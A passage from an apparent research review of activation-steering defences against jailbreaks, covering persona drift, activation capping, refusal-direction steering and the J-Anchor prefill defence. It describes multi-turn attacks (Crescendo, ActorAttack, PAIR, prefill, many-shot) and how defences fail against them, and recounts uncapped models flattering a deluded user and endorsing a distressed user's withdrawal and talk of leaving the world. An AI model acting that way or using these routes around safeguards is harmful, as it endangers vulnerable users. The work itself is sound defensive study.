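Fifteen turns may also be too few to call coding safe. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial persona drift in some of the 23 models it compared over long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one stayed nearly flat over up to 1,500 steps. The benchmark assessed the models' self-descriptions and manner of speaking, so it doesn't show how far their projections fell. But it suggests that a coding curve that is stable over 15 turns may not stay stable over a working day of agent activity.

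### How much the latest message decides

Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicts much of where the model's reply falls on the axis, which suggests that a falling curve does not simply reflect a small drift at every turn. They converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a regression from these to the replies' projections on the axis. The messages explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the projections, but only 10 percent of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

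The model seems to move to roughly where the latest message puts it. The first number is evidence against gradual erosion, because if each turn mainly added a little damage, the latest message alone would be a poor guide to the model's position. Projections were high when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical advice. They were low when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded an account of its experiences, asked it to write in a particular voice or disclosed emotional pain.

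The second number looks as if it conflicts with the first, but it doesn't. Suppose a reply's position depends only on the latest message plus random noise, so that the model has no memory of earlier turns. Let R be the share of variation in position that the message explains, and ρ the correlation between the pulls of successive messages. The share of variation in the change that the latest message explains is then

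R · (1 − ρ)² / (2 · (1 − ρR)).

With R = 0.65 and ρ = 0, this comes to about 0.33. People usually stay on a subject, though, so successive messages pull in similar directions. With ρ = 0.55, the result is 0.10, the value Lu and colleagues found. A model without any memory would produce a weak link with the change.

This doesn't prove that models have no such memory. The regression appears to pool all four subjects, and an embedding can easily tell a coding question from a confession of loneliness. The 53 to 77 percent may therefore come more from differences between subjects than from differences between turns in a therapy-like conversation. The unexplained 23 to 47 percent of the variation also leaves room for an effect of history.

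Earlier replies can also affect later ones by changing what the user writes. A warm or flattering reply invites a more intimate message, which draws a less assistant-like reply, and so on. The conversation could then drift even if each reply depended only on the message before it. In that case, a floor that corrected every reply separately might stop the drift, because the user would no longer receive the replies that encouraged them to go further.

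Raising a low projection also helps only if the low projection leads to harm. In Lu and colleagues' two-turn role experiment, the first reply's projection correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (r of 0.39 to 0.52), explaining 15 to 27 percent of their variation in a linear fit. The role prompt was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a drifted first reply from that of the instruction that caused it.

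### Four replayed conversations

To test whether capping helps in longer conversations, Lu and colleagues reran conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but with the floor switched on. They used the settings that had done best on the single-question tests.

The first conversation began with a jailbreak in which the user told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. The projection started far from the assistant end. The projection fell when the user asked for the broker's background, which required the model to invent a past, and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After several such explanations, it had returned to the normal range without any defence.

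Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier in that conversation. Once its projection had recovered, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Ordinary questions had therefore restored some of its resistance, even though the conversation had grown longer. It was still much less resistant than a model that had never seen the jailbreak. The instruction to play the broker and the model's own earlier answers were still in the context, and a normal projection did not cancel their effect.

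With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the broker, but it steered the user toward ethical alternatives or refused. The projection no longer dropped at the start. The capped model may have done better than the recovered one because it never produced the early harmful answers, so its own history contained less harmful text to continue.

The other three conversations had no jailbreak. In one, the user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen and rejected its cautious answers. The projection fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen said the user was "touching the edges of something real" and later praised the user as a pioneer. The capped model discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues objected that the uncapped replies seemed to come from a tendency to agree with the user, but they didn't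 want the model to flatly deny that an AI could have experiences.

In the next conversation, a user described a traumatic experience that they were afraid to tell anyone else about. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always be there, supported the user's plans to withdraw from other people, and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. With capping, it still offered emotional support but pointed the user toward other people.

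Llama 3.3 70B went further with a simulated user who was growing attached to it. It replied carefully at first but later claimed a special relationship, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea. With capping, the model suggested contact with others and treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to handle someone at risk.

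Capping improved all four conversations, which covered two models and quite different kinds of harm. The three without a jailbreak are stronger evidence for capping, because nobody in them was trying to defeat the defence. But there are only four, and Lu and colleagues picked them because the uncapped model had failed. The same conversations also served to check the choice of settings, so they are a weaker test than new ones would be.

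### What a replay leaves out

Because the replay uses the same user messages, any difference in the replies comes from the capping or from chance. But the user can't react to the new replies. In the delusion case, the user was answering a model that had encouraged them, and the replay sends the same lines to a model that hasn't. Some of those lines may no longer make sense, although Lu and colleagues write that this did not badly disrupt the flow of the conversation.

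For a vulnerable user, this probably makes the test harder than a real conversation would be. The capped model has to answer messages from someone the uncapped model has already drawn further in, whereas a real user who had received calmer replies might never have reached that point.

A fixed script is an easier test for the defence than a real attacker, because it doesn't adapt to the model's responses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, describes multi-turn attacks as ones in which later prompts can depend on earlier responses, and Crescendo works this way. An attacker refused by the capped broker could rephrase the request, drop the role, or choose a character that lies closer to the assistant end and still causes harm.

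A direct test would run an adaptive attacker against the capped and uncapped models under the same turn limit and plot harmful answers at every turn. Lu and colleagues give no such curve, and nobody appears to have published one since. The test should run well beyond 15 turns, since Salmani and Lewis found that safety was still declining at depth 101. If the capped curve stayed level while the uncapped one rose, capping would have stopped the accumulation. If both rose but the capped curve stayed lower, capping would only have reduced the harm at each turn.

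### Other steering methods over many turns

The closest evidence comes from studies that steer models toward other things, using methods that differ from capping, and track the effect over a conversation. Their results are mixed.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward particular concepts and checked its replies over 20 turns. 

The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36 to 10 percent with Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds a fixed vector, because the model got stuck in repetition. The share fell only from 93 to 80 percent with the new method that *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes. With a plain instruction in the system prompt, it fell from 91 to 71 percent.

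The repetition probably comes from the way transformers handle text. As a model processes each token, its attention layers cache a record of that token's activations, which every later token reads. A steered activation therefore keeps influencing the text after the model has moved past it. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering during step-by-step reasoning, describes the risk that such edits add up and cites earlier work in which editing every token made a model incoherent after a few turns. The study's method edited only about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. The effect was as strong at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first, and repetition fell.

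Capping falls between these cases. Lu and colleagues apply it at every token, which is the risky arrangement, but it only raises projections that are below a threshold. If earlier capped tokens in the cache already bring a new token's projection up to that threshold, capping leaves the token alone, whereas a fixed vector would push it further. Capping should therefore be less prone to runaway repetition, though nobody seems to have tested this over dozens of turns.

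*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers some support for gentler correction. It compared three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B over several turns. When the task was to counter dismissiveness, the method that kept replies far along the steering vector at every turn became more repetitive, with the share of repeated four-token phrases within its replies rising from about 4 to 18 percent by turn 9. A method that stayed much closer to normal behaviour showed no such rise.

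Other studies have tested whether steering keeps its effect over a conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered the values that Llama 3.1 8B expressed while a simulated user pushed in the same direction. The effect of adding a fixed vector peaked within three or four turns and then drifted back toward zero. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) compared steering and prompting as ways to give a model an occupational role, using the same 18 conversations of 30 turns. The model lost the role about as quickly either way. Steering was 13.3 percentage points ahead over the last five turns, but the researchers chose that window after seeing their first results and call the lead suggestive. Steering may have strengthened the role without slowing its decline, which would be a serious weakness in a jailbreak defence. Both studies used a fixed vector, or something close to it, on small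 models, so they are weak evidence about a floor.

### Where the persona is held between turns

Two small experiments suggest that the model's persona persists in the cache, so correcting each reply separately may not be enough. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reran the conversation about AI consciousness on Qwen 3 32B, this time capping only the tokens that the model generated, not the user's.

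As expected, capping kept the projection of the model's own tokens near the assistant end, while without capping it drifted away. On the user's tokens, the capped and uncapped projections were nearly identical throughout. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the axis represents the model's current persona only while the model is writing, and that it represents something about the user while the model reads the user's message.

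A persona may persist from one reply to the next through the cached entries for the model's own past tokens. One experiment tested this by loading Qwen with the drifted conversation and shifting those entries by about 15 percent along the axis at layers 32 to 47, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 further questions, a judge scored the replies from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the "awakened" character), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

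The model therefore seems to rebuild its persona partly from its own earlier activations. The evidence comes from one conversation on one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. The edited score did not reach zero, so the text of the conversation probably carries part of the persona too. Coding agents often replace a long history with a short summary to save space. This discards the old activations, but in the *ContextEcho* benchmark it did not reliably reset persona drift, which also suggests that the text carries part of the persona.

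This gives capping a way to counter accumulation, because a floor applied from the first turn changes both the current reply and the cached content that later replies depend on. It would also explain why the capped broker did better than the one whose projection had recovered on its own.

It therefore matters when capping starts. A service might prefer to leave it off until it detects drift, to spare ordinary conversations. By then the cache would already hold the drifted replies, and capping only new tokens would leave them there. The service could process the whole conversation again with capping on, but the harmful text would remain. Ududec and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and Butlin, found that a model is hard to steer back once it has entered an "evil" persona during a conversation. The broker's partial recovery after a few ordinary questions suggests that shallower roles are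 easier to leave.

Capping can apply to all tokens or only to those the model generates. If the axis represents the user while the model reads, a floor on the user's tokens may distort the model's picture of that person, especially when their messages are emotional. Capping only the model's own tokens would avoid this, but Beckmann and Butlin report projections for that version, not its rate of harmful answers. This version could also leave the model open to many-shot jailbreaks. The invented replies in such a prompt arrive inside the user's message, so a floor on generated tokens would not change them, and the model would read their uncorrected activations from the cache.

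## What capping costs role-play, fiction and ordinary conversation

Lu and colleagues replayed four conversations with capping, and the uncapped model had gone wrong in all of them. A company that capped a deployed model would apply the same floor to every conversation, including those with novelists, players of fantasy games and people describing a bad week. Nobody appears to have measured how capping affects conversations like these. There are good reasons to expect it to make them worse, and some evidence about how.

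### Harmless conversations that lower the projection

The kinds of message that lowered the projection in the drift experiment can be innocent. In examples from Lu and colleagues, one user wants a passage made rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism, and another recalls hands shaking badly in a pottery class.

In Qwen 3 32B, poets, pirates and comedians were among the roles least like the default assistant, while interpreters and moderators were among the closest to it. A floor's correction grows with distance from the default assistant, so it should be strongest for the characters that fiction writers want most and barely change the reply to someone who asks for feedback in the manner of a professor.

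The floor would also give the same push to the angel and the demon, which lie about equally far from the assistant. Changing the angel's voice would reduce harm much less than changing the demon's, because the angel was less dangerous already.

Some low projections also rise without intervention. Lu and colleagues tracked conversations along the first principal component, a direction close to the Assistant Axis, and found that writing conversations occasionally started low and then rose. A floor would correct those early replies too.

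### How often the floor acts

Capping probably acts on many more of the default assistant's replies than Anthropic's description of a light-touch intervention suggests, because the floor sits near the average projection of those replies. This is inferred from the floor's position, not measured. If the projections of tokens in ordinary replies are spread symmetrically around that average, about half fall below the floor at any one capped layer. If their distribution is also normal, the average correction to those tokens would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

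The best setting for Qwen caps eight layers. If the same tokens were low at all eight, half of all tokens would go uncorrected. If the layers were independent, only one token in 256 would. The true figure is probably much closer to half, because each layer adds to the previous layer's output, and a correction at the first capped layer carries forward to the rest.

Capping would affect in-character replies more than ordinary assistant replies. Lu and colleagues call a floor at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th, which makes sense only if they counted percentiles down from the assistant end. If so, three quarters of the responses in their calibration set fall below the floor they chose, the 25th percentile, and many of those responses come from models playing a role.

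Frequent changes to activations don't necessarily harm the output, since a small change may not alter a single word. The floor may also act on fewer than half of tokens, if a few fall far below the average and most sit just above it. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Anthropic report how often the floor acts, and no one else appears to have published a figure. A developer could easily measure this by logging the share of tokens the floor affects, and how far it moves their activations, on ordinary chats, fiction and attacks.

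Lowering the floor would reduce the interference. If the values are normally distributed, a floor one standard deviation below the average would act on 16 percent of ordinary tokens at a given layer, and a floor two standard deviations below would act on about 2 percent. Either floor would also protect less.

### What the existing tests measure

The best direct evidence of how capping affects role-play is the replayed insider-trading conversation, in which the capped model still played the broker but suggested lawful alternatives or refused. A defence should do this when a user wants to trade on secrets, but a crime novelist would lose the character's defining trait, a willingness to break the law.

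Anthropic also reports that steering toward the assistant end made models more resistant to role-play prompts in general. That experiment used a constant push rather than a floor, so it only hints at how capping would affect role-play. Of Lu and colleagues' benchmarks, only EQ-Bench touches on soft skills, and none measures character consistency or story quality.

Tests of other steering defences show that such a set of benchmarks can miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested several interventions that a developer applies while the model runs. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, but refusals on two sets of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points under refusal steering and under one family of the new interventions. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on such requests.

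Steering also seems to have side effects often. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds a statistically significant side effect in 33 to 50 percent of the behaviour pairs tested across three models, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. Many of these came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. If capping has a similar side effect, it could make prose shorter or plainer without changing any of the benchmark scores much. But this result is about steering in general, and capping may have smaller side effects because it only raises projections that fall below a floor.

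### How the assistant breaks into a role

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what a push toward the assistant might do to a character. It examines a model's internal features using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept.

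Researchers ran Google's Gemma 3 4B on 42,500 emotional prompts. It replied as the default assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or by writing a short story. The researchers kept the features that distinguished these settings, then amplified and suppressed each one to see how the text changed. Changing a few of these features made the model write as the assistant, but changes of similar size in random directions never did.

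| Kind of feature | Effect when amplified | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summoning | The assistant replaces the character or narrator and comments on the task | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Trait | The character keeps its identity but picks up the assistant's habits | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Identity | The character takes on parts of an AI's identity | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The summoning features do the most obvious damage to role-play. Amplifying one makes the model stop playing the character and describe what playing it would feel like, while amplifying another makes it offer a list of options. Three of the four brought the assistant back after the character had spoken, but only when the steering covered at least part of the user's next message. This suggests that capping only the tokens the model generates, as Beckmann and Butlin tried, might disrupt roles less than capping every token.

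Depth may also matter. The summoning features appeared only at layer 9 of Gemma's 34, about a quarter of the way through. Capping starts about 70 percent of the way through Qwen and Llama, and at that depth Gemma's remaining features mostly represent tone and subject matter. If larger models are organised similarly, a late cap is unlikely to make the model abandon a role outright and more likely to make the character sound less like itself, which fits the broker who kept his job title.

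Some of the assistant's traits remain even when the model plays a role. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the default assistant and for each of the four characters. The trait features were almost entirely absent from characters in stories. Because a role-played dog or robot already has some of the assistant's traits, a moderate push toward the assistant end may change it less than one would expect. The push could still make characters who shouldn't comfort people, such as villains, more likely to do so.

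Danilov and colleagues also found features that seem to switch on immersion. The clearest was active in 4 percent of the default assistant's samples, in all of the stories, and in nearly all samples from three of the four characters. It was active in 45 percent of samples from the fourth, an English teacher, who was the character most like the assistant. Suppressing the immersion features made characters simpler and often made the model write an assistant's preamble before the scene. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a similar feature made an elven archivist introduce herself as an expert in "information management, classification, and retrieval".

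Danilov and colleagues consider immersion a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. If that is right, a floor on the axis should weaken immersion, and the archivist example shows how the result might read. The size of the effect is harder to estimate from their study. They steered at twice each feature's peak activation to make the changes easy to see, which is probably far more than a floor adds, and they tested only four characters in replies of just 50 tokens. The effect on third-person fiction is even harder to predict, because the Assistant Axis came from answers given in character, not from narrated stories.

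### A test that would settle the cost

A direct test would run the same long role-plays with and without the cap. It could follow the paired design that Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had given a model a role, such as cardiologist, and removed the role from a copy of each. They extended both versions to conversations of three to five turns with the same simulated user. Across eight models, the role generally deepened the expert content but lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 percentage points.

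Because of that loss, a capping test also needs conversations without a role. Otherwise, a tester might blame the cap for errors the role caused. The cap might even restore some of the lost accuracy by pulling the model partway out of its role.

The characters should vary in how far they are from the assistant and how much harm they invite. The angel and the demon cover the distant cases, and an honest tax adviser and a fraudulent one would cover the near ones. The conversations should run to 30 turns or more, since a cap that changes each reply slightly could make a character blander over time. Some should be ordinary talk with a user in distress, and others should be stories in which the model plays no role.

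Existing benchmarks measure fidelity to a character. *AdaMARP* (2026) includes a scoring guide that covers whether a character would still be recognisable with the names hidden, and whether its tone fits the persona "rather than a generic 'AI Assistant' tone". A flattened character would lose points on both. Ji and colleagues score how well a reply reflects the assigned role's experience and values, and whether its voice stays consistent across turns.

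Raters would also need a rule for telling a character's refusals from the assistant's. The instructions for role-playing models in *ANIMASK* (2026) allow hesitation and refusal whenever they fit the character. A knight who won't betray his king is in character, but if he won't discuss swords because weapons are dangerous, the model is answering as the assistant instead of the knight.

To measure quality, Lu and colleagues suggest having a judge model compare capped and uncapped replies, and human readers could do the same without knowing which replies were capped. Measuring harm requires a judge that can distinguish a frightening villain from instructions a reader could use to cause harm. The prompt for Lu and colleagues' harm judge treats racism in a fictional setting as harmless if it doesn't carry over to real life. However, that judge saw only the first 512 tokens of each reply, too few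 for a long scene.

The test would have to be fairly large. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the rate at which a production role-play system broke its character instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent over seven versions. If a cap raised such a rate from 6 to 9 percent, detecting the rise with 80 percent probability would take about 1,200 scored conversations in each condition, though pairing them would reduce the number. A test with fifty conversations could miss a loss that users would notice.

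Most developers would accept some loss of role-play fidelity if capping also reduced harm and the loss was mainly in characters like the demon and the fraudster. But if the angel lost as much fidelity as the demon, capping would be degrading harmless fiction that doesn't need the protection.

### Who gains from a firm default

The case for a firm default rests on users who never asked for role-play. Danilov and colleagues found their immersion feature active in as many as 23 percent of the default assistant's replies to users expressing stress, and 16 percent of those to angry users, though no role or story had been requested. In some of these replies the assistant wrote stage directions or spoke theatrically. In simulated ten-turn conversations with emotional users, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama began at zero and reached the average level of its role-played characters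 by the fourth turn. Neutral conversations stayed near zero in both models. A model that starts acting serves distressed users badly, so a floor that prevented this would help them.

Many people, however, do want the model to perform a character. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) draws on Reddit posts about Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. Users described working through writer's block, developing character arcs, replaying plots from shows, and putting a fictional character through therapy. One young user in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) had developed a three-book plot. A model that sounds like a records manager when asked to play an elf is useless to these people, and they would reasonably see this as a defect.

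The two groups overlap, so the dispute is hard to settle by giving each its own product. Young users in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also came to the characters to rant and vent, and a platform that removed the floor for fiction would remove it for them as well. If the platform instead offered a separate fiction mode with a lower floor, attackers would choose that mode.

On current evidence, a floor is easier to justify in a general assistant than on a role-play platform. Most requests to a general assistant are for bounded tasks that keep the model near the assistant end, and the users most exposed to drift haven't chosen it. People come to a role-play platform for characters far from the assistant, and the floor restricts harmless characters along with dangerous ones. Such a platform would do better with a defence that acts on harmful requests without changing the character's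 voice.

No developer appears to have reported using activation capping in a deployed model. Anthropic worked with Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the internals of language models, on a public research demonstration that lets visitors chat with a standard model and a capped one. The demonstration could be used to ask novelists which version they prefer, but Anthropic's account of it includes no such results.

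## Restoring the refusal signal at every turn

Activation capping pushes a model's whole character toward the assistant, so it affects harmless personas, such as an elf, as well as dangerous ones, such as a smuggler. A narrower defence would act only on the model's tendency to refuse. If that tendency weakens as a conversation grows, a service could push the activations back toward refusal on each new turn.

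Whether restoring the refusal signal can work depends on what has changed inside the model by the time it complies. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and answer anyway. A defence can do much more in the second case, because it can use that representation to detect when refusal needs restoring.

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) found the more favourable pattern. They had models read the beginning of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and measured a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal at each token. Both signals weakened as the compliant text grew. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal had not. They call this refusal-state erosion.

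### The refusal direction

In symbols, the refusal direction is a scaled difference of means:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests) / (length of that difference)

Suppose the two averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8), the direction in the earlier examples. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one such direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal across a wide range of harmful requests. Several of the studies below adopt their method.

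Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction mixes the two. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to separate them by comparing activations at the last token before the reply for harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Since both groups are harmful, the difference should mostly reflect refusal.

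### Three ways to push

The simplest method adds the same amount to every token, whatever the conversation contains:

h ← h + αr

Here h is the activation and α is the strength of the push, which the developer has to choose by trial. *Constitutional adapters* tested 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and settled on 0.3, which gave the best defence with an acceptable increase of about 10 percentage points in refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

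A gated push adds αr only when a detector's reading exceeds a threshold. Kwon and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at each layer, average it over all layers, and steer if the average is above zero. Other gates try to detect harmful content instead.

The last option computes the size of the push from the current state. Activation capping works this way, and its rule could be applied directly to r instead of the Assistant Axis. But a floor makes less sense for refusal, because a model should stay near its assistant character in most conversations but refuse very few requests. A floor high enough to cause refusals would cause them for everyone, so this kind of push needs a separate signal for when refusal is appropriate.

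### One conversation, three defences

A hypothetical model refuses whenever its refusal projection is 5 or more. An attacker makes the same harmful request at turns 1, 4 and 8 of a conversation, and the projection falls from 8 to 4 to 2 as compliant text accumulates. Another user makes a harmless request at the same turns, and the projection is 2 each time.

| Defence | Request | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 |
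|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | harmful | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| None | harmless | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed push of 3 | harmful | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed push of 3 | harmless | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Push of 6 if the refusal projection is above 3 | harmful | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Push of 6 if the refusal projection is above 3 | harmless | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise to 6 if harmfulness is above 3 | harmful | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Raise to 6 if harmfulness is above 3 | harmless | 2 | 2 | 2 |

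Without a defence, the model refuses the harmful request only at turn 1. The fixed push of 3 is just large enough to make the model refuse that request at turn 8, but the same push makes it refuse the harmless request at every turn. With a smaller push, the model would answer both requests at turn 8. No fixed push can make it refuse only the harmful one at that turn, because both start from 2.

The gate correctly stays shut for the harmless request and stops the harmful one at turns 1 and 4. At turn 8 it fails to open for the harmful one, because the erosion has weakened the signal it measures. Lowering its threshold below 2 would open it for the harmless request too.

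The last two rows use a separate harmfulness reading, which in this example falls from 6 to 5 to 4 for the harmful request and stays at 1 for the harmless one. The push is 0 at turn 1, 2 at turn 4 and 4 at turn 8, so it grows as refusal weakens. This works only if the harmfulness reading outlasts the refusal signal, as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest it does. The example also assumes that refusal erodes completely. If some refusal survives, a well-placed gate could still separate the two requests, with less room for error at each turn.

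### A fixed push against Crescendo

*Constitutional adapters* directly tested the fixed push on multi-turn attacks, and the push did badly. The study compared it with small add-ons, trained on written principles, that work on a frozen model. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 synthetic documents based on Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. The documents were advice conversations and stories about AI characters who follow the principles, and none contained a jailbreak. A second set of similar size was based on a handbook on careful work that does not cover values.

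They trained two kinds of add-on on each set. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small change to the model's weights that a service can switch on and scale while the model runs. A ReLU steer instead adds a learned vector to the model's activations, with a strength that depends on the current activation and can be zero. For the final version, which they call a constitutional adapter, they subtracted the add-on trained on the handbook from the one trained on the constitution. This should remove effects of style and format that both sets share.

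Best-of-75 and PAIR send each attempt to the defended model as a new single message. In best-of-75, the attacker tries up to 75 random variations of one prompt, and in PAIR, another model rewrites the prompt after each failure. Crescendo and ActorAttack are multi-turn conversations, and ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through questions about people or things connected with it. The table gives attack success rates calculated from the published changes, averaged over both kinds of add-on and three training runs of each.

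| Defence | Best-of-75 | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Refusal steering | 24% | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Constitution add-on | 37% | 27% | 87% | 77% |
| Constitution minus handbook | 21% | 8% | 80% | 55% |

Refusal steering nearly stopped PAIR but barely affected Crescendo. Averaged over the two multi-turn attacks, it improved defence by less than 8 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the constitution add-ons and about 30 for the subtracted versions. Crescendo still succeeded about four times in five against the best group of defences. Results also varied widely between training runs. The subtracted ReLU steer cut Crescendo's success by 3.5 points in one run and by 28.2 in another, so developers would need to test the specific add-on they plan to use.

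The researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a single-message jailbreak. As the padding grew, a safety instruction in the system prompt lost its effect, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. Fixed refusal steering held up because it acts on every token, regardless of position. Its weakness under Crescendo must therefore come from what the earlier turns contain, and not just from their length.

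The refusal direction may also be the wrong one to strengthen. The vectors that the ReLU steers learned were almost at right angles to it at the same layer, yet they worked better against multi-turn attacks. A Crescendo conversation may not be the kind of input that triggers refusal, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested. If so, pushing harder toward refusal would be a crude substitute for the model recognising where the conversation is heading.

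The add-ons also made the model worse at programming. The undefended model passed 45.8 percent of a set of programming tasks. The subtracted LoRAs lowered that by 19 to 22 points and refusal steering by only 2. The subtracted ReLU steers lowered it by 6 to 10 points, which is still a lot for a coding assistant.

### Letting a small network choose the push

A single direction pushes every activation the same way. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, instead train a small separate network to give each activation a score, which they call its energy. The network learns to give low energy to activations from replies that help with harmless requests or refuse harmful ones, and high energy to activations from false refusals and successful jailbreaks. At every generated token, the method moves the activation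 a small step in the direction that lowers its energy fastest:

h ← h − η · ∇E(h)

where ∇E(h) is the slope of the energy at the current activation and η sets the size of the step. Both the direction and the size of the push therefore depend on the state. If the slope is nearly flat, as it should be in ordinary conversations, the push is tiny.

The main aim was to reduce over-refusal. On a hard set of harmless requests, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance from 57.3 to 82.6 percent without raising its compliance with harmful requests. The average time per reply rose from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds.

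Jiang and colleagues then tested the method on two multi-turn benchmarks. In X-Teaming, several AI agents plan an attack conversation and adapt it as they go. SafeDialBench scores how well a model identifies unsafe content in a dialogue. They report a significantly lower attack success rate on X-Teaming than for the other steering methods. They attribute this to their method reassessing the state at every step.

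But those other methods were weak baselines. In the single-message tests on Llama, they all made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than no steering did. The training labels are also crude. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and every token in the reply received the same label. A state-dependent push might well suit multi-turn attacks, but these results don't show how much of the erosion it prevents.

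### A gate one turn later

A gated defence can push the model toward refusal only if its gate opens. Kwon and colleagues are among the few who checked whether theirs still opens when the harmful request isn't the first message. They put one harmless exchange on a related subject before each of 200 harmful prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gate opened for 186 of the prompts (93.0 percent) when they stood alone and for 179 (89.5 percent) after the harmless exchange.

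The loss is small, but it came after only one harmless question and its answer. If every further exchange lowered the rate by the same proportion, ten of them would bring it down to about 63 percent. The experiment does not show that the decline would continue at that pace, and an attacker's turns would probably lower the rate more than harmless ones.

Their gate's threshold also could not be lowered much without causing many false alarms. In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, the gate opened for 76.5 percent of the harmful ones on Llama, and 95.9 percent of its openings were correct. Lowering the threshold slightly, from 0 to −0.1, raised the share of harmful prompts caught to 96.7 percent, but more than a third of the openings were then false alarms. A service that lowered the threshold as conversations grew longer, to make up for a fading signal, would refuse more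 harmless requests.

Kwon and colleagues chose a gate that detects the refusal signal because the alternatives they tried were less stable. A gate that detected harmful input at one layer opened on many ordinary mathematics questions, and another that compared each prompt with typical harmful and harmless ones missed many adversarial prompts. This is a fair reason to rely on refusal for single messages, but doing so becomes a problem in long conversations, because refusal is the signal that Yang and colleagues saw fade first.

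The refusal steering also follows a schedule. It starts strong, falls to half strength a quarter of the way to the maximum reply length, and reaches zero by the end, while a second kind of steering, toward explanations and safe alternatives, grows stronger. This makes the refusal more helpful, but an attacker who gets the model past its opening sentences would meet less and less resistance.

### J-Anchor and the reply that has already begun

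J-Anchor is the closest thing to a test of restoring refusal when the context already contains compliant text. It targets the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The short prefill was one sentence promising detailed step-by-step instructions, followed by the number 1. The deep prefill was 500 tokens of a harmful answer, which Yang and colleagues generated using a model with its refusals removed.

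The method needs measures of refusal and harmfulness that work at any token, so Yang and colleagues derive them from words rather than from averages over prompts. They list words that go with refusing, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words that go with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer alters what the model will later write, turns each word into a direction at that layer. They then reduce the refusal directions to several main ones and the harmfulness directions to one, and express every reading in standard deviations above the average for 500 harmless prompts and their answers.

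The defence runs in the following steps:

1. Just before the reply begins, it reads both signals. At that point the model has seen the request but none of the attacker's text.
2. If neither signal is clearly raised, it leaves the whole reply alone.
3. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal direction, equal to the larger of the refusal and harmfulness readings multiplied by a factor ρ, which is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
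4. As the model processes the attacker's text, it raises any refusal reading that is below its target.
5. While the model writes, it does the same, but only when refusal falls below the level it had before the attack.

Suppose that before the reply the refusal reading is 1.5, the harmfulness reading is 2 and ρ is 3, which gives a target of 6. If the attacker's text lowers the refusal reading to 0.2, the defence adds 5.8 standard deviations. The target is four times the refusal reading before the attack, so "restoration" understates what the method does.

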